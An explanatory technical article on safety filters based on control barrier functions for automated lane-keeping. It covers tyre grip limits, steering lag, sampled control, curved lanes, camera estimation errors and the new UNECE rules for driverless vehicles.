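| 25 m/s | 39 m/s² (about 4 g) |

These figures are calculated from the published formulas. Ordinary tyres on a dry road provide roughly 0.8 to 1 g of grip, so at 25 m/s the filter would need at least four times what is available. A grip of 0.8 g is not enough for the worst state above about 11 m/s, or 40 km/h. On a slippery road with only 0.3 g, the limit is about 7 m/s, which is slower than two of the three track tests.

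Most states on the edge of the ellipse need a smaller correction than this, so a faster car can still stay inside from some of them, but only on a small part of the edge. At 25 m/s and 0.8 g, a car on the edge and left of the centre line can stay inside only if it points no more than about 1.1° towards the left line.

An engineer can avoid the problem by certifying a set that depends on speed, as the turning-circle set does. Very close to the limit of grip, even a speed-dependent set is not enough, because the car no longer goes where its wheels point. Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) study this region in *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*. They point out that electronic stability control keeps a car within a small range of states where it is stable without correction, whereas a skilled driver can control a car that is drifting. A safety system with that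 skill would have more manoeuvres available in an emergency.

### Steering that responds late

The delay seen on the track is the subject of the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues. They model it as a first-order lag. If u is the commanded value of tan δ and e is the value the wheels have actually reached, then

de/dt = (u − e)/τ

With τ = 0.3 seconds, the wheels cover 63% of the way to a new constant command in the first 0.3 seconds.

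The simple filter fails here because its command no longer has any immediate effect on h. The immediate change in h depends on e, which is the result of earlier commands. The car from the earlier examples is travelling at 8 m/s, 0.5 m left of the centre line and pointing 2.9° to the left, so the filter commands at least 4.3° to the right. If the wheels are straight when the command arrives, the car leaves the ellipse about 0.06 seconds later, almost as soon as it would with no correction. By the same calculation, its front corner still stays about 15 cm inside the lane line, much as on the track, so the guarantee fails even though the car stays in its lane. In the simulations of Chen and colleagues, at 10 m/s, the lagged car also left the ellipse.

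Their remedy is to apply the filter to the state predicted a time τ ahead:

ŷ = y + τVψ

ψ̂ = ψ + τ(V/l)e

For small headings, differentiating these gives

dŷ/dt = Vψ̂

dψ̂/dt = (V/l)u

The actual wheel angle e no longer appears in the equations. The predicted state obeys exactly the equations of a car without lag, and the command u acts on it immediately. The filter can therefore use the old threshold formula with ŷ and ψ̂ in place of y and ψ, without a new tuning constant. Because h is concave, the real state also stays in the ellipse.

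Allowing for the lag shrinks the set of starting states, because both the present and the predicted state have to be inside the ellipse. A longer lag shrinks it further. The example car with straight wheels is not in the set, because its predicted state, 0.62 m from the centre line after 0.3 seconds at its present heading, is outside the ellipse. The car is in the set only if its wheels have already turned about 4.3° to the right.

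Chen, Molnar and Orosz (2026) compared this filter with two standard ways of handling a lag, backstepping and a high-order barrier. Backstepping also kept the car safe, but it certified fewer states and used larger steering angles. The simulation of the high-order barrier stopped near a state where the car is centred and parallel to the lane but its wheels are turned. In that state the command has no effect on the barrier, and close to it the formula can give arbitrarily large steering commands. Chen and colleagues add that neither standard design guarantees a feasible command when the steering has limits, even if the original filter without lag respected those limits.

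The new guarantee holds only if the filter is given the lag and the actual wheel angle, the heading is small and, as before, the tyres do not slip. All the tests in the study were simulations.

### A filter that acts at intervals

A computer calculates a command, holds it for a fixed time and then calculates the next one. At 200 Hz the interval is 5 milliseconds, and a car at 10 m/s moves 5 cm in that time. This is close enough to continuous correction for most purposes. A slower filter can have problems, surprisingly, in the states where the barrier condition allows every steering angle.

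One such state is 0.5 m left of the centre line with the car pointing 6.7° to the right, where the filter passes whatever the network commands. Suppose that at 8 m/s the network commands 45° to the left. If the filter checks again after 5 milliseconds, h has risen slightly and nothing is lost. If it checks after 50 milliseconds, the modelled car has swung round to point left and h has fallen by 53%. With α₀ = 1 per second, a continuous filter would have allowed a loss of at most 5% in that time. (Real tyres could not turn the car so sharply, but the certificate is about the model.)

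A filter for a sampled controller should therefore check where the car will be at the next step. The rule of Wabersich and colleagues does this by letting h fall by at most a fraction s of its value per step. They simulated steering at 30 km/h with a step of 50 milliseconds and a limit of 0.3 m on the sideways error. Their car model had six state variables, including the steering angle and how fast it changes, so the prediction included the steering's response.

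They chose low values, s = 0.05 and s = 0.1, because the steps were long compared with the car's motion. If h could fall to zero in a single step, the next command alone would have to keep it from going negative, with no time for a second attempt. At 20 steps a second, s = 0.05 lets h lose at most 64% of its value in a second, about the same as α₀ = 1 in the continuous condition, the value used in the track tests. Doubling s to 0.1 raises the possible loss to 88%.

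The exact filter took about 6 of the 50 milliseconds available per step. The researchers also trained a neural network to estimate h. The filter still behaved as intended with this estimate, but the guarantee is then only that the car converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the network's error. Even the exact filter's guarantee covers only the sampled instants of a linear model, so an engineer still has to bound what the car does between samples.

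### Lanes that bend

On a bend the lane turns under the car. If the road curves left with radius ρ, the heading relative to the lane changes at about

dψ/dt = (V/l)(tan δ − l/ρ)

so every threshold on tan δ moves to the left by l/ρ. For the test car this is 0.3° on a bend of 500 m radius and 3.2° on one of 50 m. A filter that knows the curvature can simply add the term. A filter that takes the road for straight is too permissive towards the outside of the bend.

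Following a bend also uses some of the car's grip: at 25 m/s, a 500 m bend takes 1.25 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If the limit is 0.3 g, or 2.9 m/s², only 1.7 m/s² remains to stop a drift towards the outside, so the car needs about 74% more room to stop it than on a straight road. The safe set therefore has to shrink, and adding l/ρ to the threshold does not do this. The barrier of Xu and colleagues is designed for a range of curvatures, while Chen and colleagues leave curved roads to future work.

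The filter also needs the intended lane as an input. Vörös and colleagues assume that another part of the system detects whether the driver means to leave the lane. Without that information, the filter would resist a deliberate lane change as firmly as an accidental drift.

### When a camera measures the state

On the test track, satellite positioning supplied the car's position and heading. A production car usually has to estimate them from camera images, and an error in the estimate moves the steering limit. The effect on the example car, with the ellipse and α₀ = 1 per second, is easy to calculate:

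| Estimate | Offset to the left | Heading to the left | Least steering to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 m | 2.9° | 4.3° |
| Offset 10 cm too small | 0.40 m | 2.9° | 2.9° |
| Heading 1° too small | 0.50 m | 1.9° | 2.5° |
| Both errors | 0.40 m | 1.9° | 1.0° |

With both errors, the filter accepts a steering command less than a quarter as large as the true state requires. It gives no warning, because the condition holds in its calculation.

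If the errors have known bounds, the filter can allow for them by applying the strictest limit among all the states that fit the estimate. A verifier does the same calculation for one cell. This leaves the car less room. With errors of up to 10 cm and 1°, a car that seems parallel to the lane is certain to be inside the ellipse only up to 0.48 m from the centre line, compared with 0.60 m for perfect measurements. The larger problem is that nobody can give an error bound for a trained vision network that holds in all weather and light.

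Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, try to learn such a bound from data. They recorded 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states in CARLA, on three roads and in 20 kinds of weather. They used these pairs to train a network that takes an estimate and returns a set of true states that could have produced it. While the car drives, the method picks the riskiest state in this set and passes it to the controller in place of the estimate.

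The car provably stays in its safe set if two conditions hold. The true state must always lie in the set that the network returns, and any command that is safe for a riskier state must also be safe for a less risky one. The second condition suits braking, because braking early enough to avoid a close car also avoids a distant one. It suits steering less well. If the set contains states on both sides of the lane, a hard right turn that would save a car near the left line may endanger one near the right line.

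The tests combined lane-keeping with adaptive cruise control in 54 scenarios, covering every combination of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect measurements, every scenario ended safely. With learned perception, the nine clear-weather scenarios were safe, but all 45 in fog, rain or darkness were unsafe. The researchers deliberately chose extreme weather, so these results are weak evidence of how often perception fails on ordinary roads. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe, and those runs took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect measurements.

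In the other 12, the true state was at some point outside the predicted set, so the theorem did not apply. On test data the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. That rate, though good for a prediction, is poor for the premise of a proof, because a single drive involves a great many estimates. The result also depended heavily on the controller. With the same cameras and weather, the correction worked in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one steering method but in only six with another. An engineer therefore can't certify the perception once and assume the certificate holds with any controller.

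What a certificate covers also depends on the definition of "unsafe". Miao and colleagues count a lane departure when the car's distance from the lane centre reaches half the lane width, by which point half of the car is over the line. The corner inequalities of Vörös and colleagues are much stricter.

Some networks steer directly from the image, without producing an estimate that could be corrected. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025), Ma, Wu and colleagues verify a lane-following controller of this kind. They first train a second network to generate the image the camera would see from a given state. Ten extra inputs to this network represent everything else that affects the image, such as light and road texture. A verifier then checks that the car, from a given starting state, stays close enough to the lane centre for K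 steps, whatever values the extra inputs take at each step.

The verifier cannot do this for every starting state, so the researchers sample them. If N is the number of sampled states and V the number that pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a random start is safe for K steps is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

(Here V and δ do not stand for speed and steering.) Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states. At 95% confidence, the square-root term in the formula is about 0.03, so the guarantee cannot exceed 97% even if all the states are safe. A guarantee of 99.9% would need more than 1.8 million states, all of them safe.

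This guarantee is weaker than a barrier's because it covers only a limited number of steps from a random start drawn from the sampled distribution, whereas a barrier covers every state in the set for all time. It also assumes that the generator can come within a fixed error of any image the real camera might produce. The study's images were greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels, a low resolution that Ma and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Within these limits, their training raised the guaranteed probability well above that of three other methods, both in simulation and for a one-tenth-scale car in a model city, with little loss in normal driving performance.

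Estornell, Jung and Everett avoid the learned generator in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025). They split the picture into objects, describe how each one shifts or rotates as the state changes, and calculate bounds on every pixel. These bounds are sound, so the proof no longer needs the premise about the generator. But the method needs such rules for everything that moves in the scene, and nobody has them for a wet road at night. The tests used simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

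### What regulators ask for

The vehicle-regulation forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under these rules, manufacturers must use a safety case to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The rules set no single performance figure that every vehicle has to reach.

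The evidence a manufacturer has to supply includes a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal that went to the forum. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), the vehicle must store data about its automated driving, and the safety management has to pass an audit.

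A companion regulation, provisionally numbered 185, covers vehicle approvals that countries recognise from one another. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. According to a Council of the EU document, the forum could amend UN Regulation No. 157, the older regulation on automated lane-keeping, at its June session.

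In a safety case, a mathematical proof supports one claim, for example that a network never chooses a steering angle outside the limits anywhere in the safe set. Testing cannot establish that claim, because it only samples states. The five premises need their own evidence, which testing can provide. Track tests can measure the steering lag and the available grip, and road tests can measure the camera's errors in different weather. After release, the car can keep checking some of the premises, for instance by comparing its measured yaw rate with the model's prediction, (V/l) tan δ. A growing gap would mean that the tyres are slipping or the steering is late.

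The safety case also has to include the limits of the proof. A proposal of 10 June 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document each simulation tool's scope and limitations. They should do the same for the model behind a certificate. For the lane ellipse, the documented limits would include a top speed of about 11 m/s on a road with 0.8 g of grip, and a lower one in the wet.

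Regulators and buyers also care about how often the system intervenes unnecessarily, which no safety proof covers. *Safety-critical lane-keeping-assistance system*, a paper from Jeonbuk National University, combines a barrier with a predictive controller to meet the regulatory requirements for lane-keeping assistance and avoid unnecessary early interventions. A smaller safe set makes the proof easier to defend when there is lag, camera error or poor grip, but it also makes the car correct drivers who are in no danger.

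It is not yet clear how much weight an approval authority will give to a proof. The working party has been drafting guidance on the evidence the new rules call for, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a revised draft for the working party's September 2026 session.
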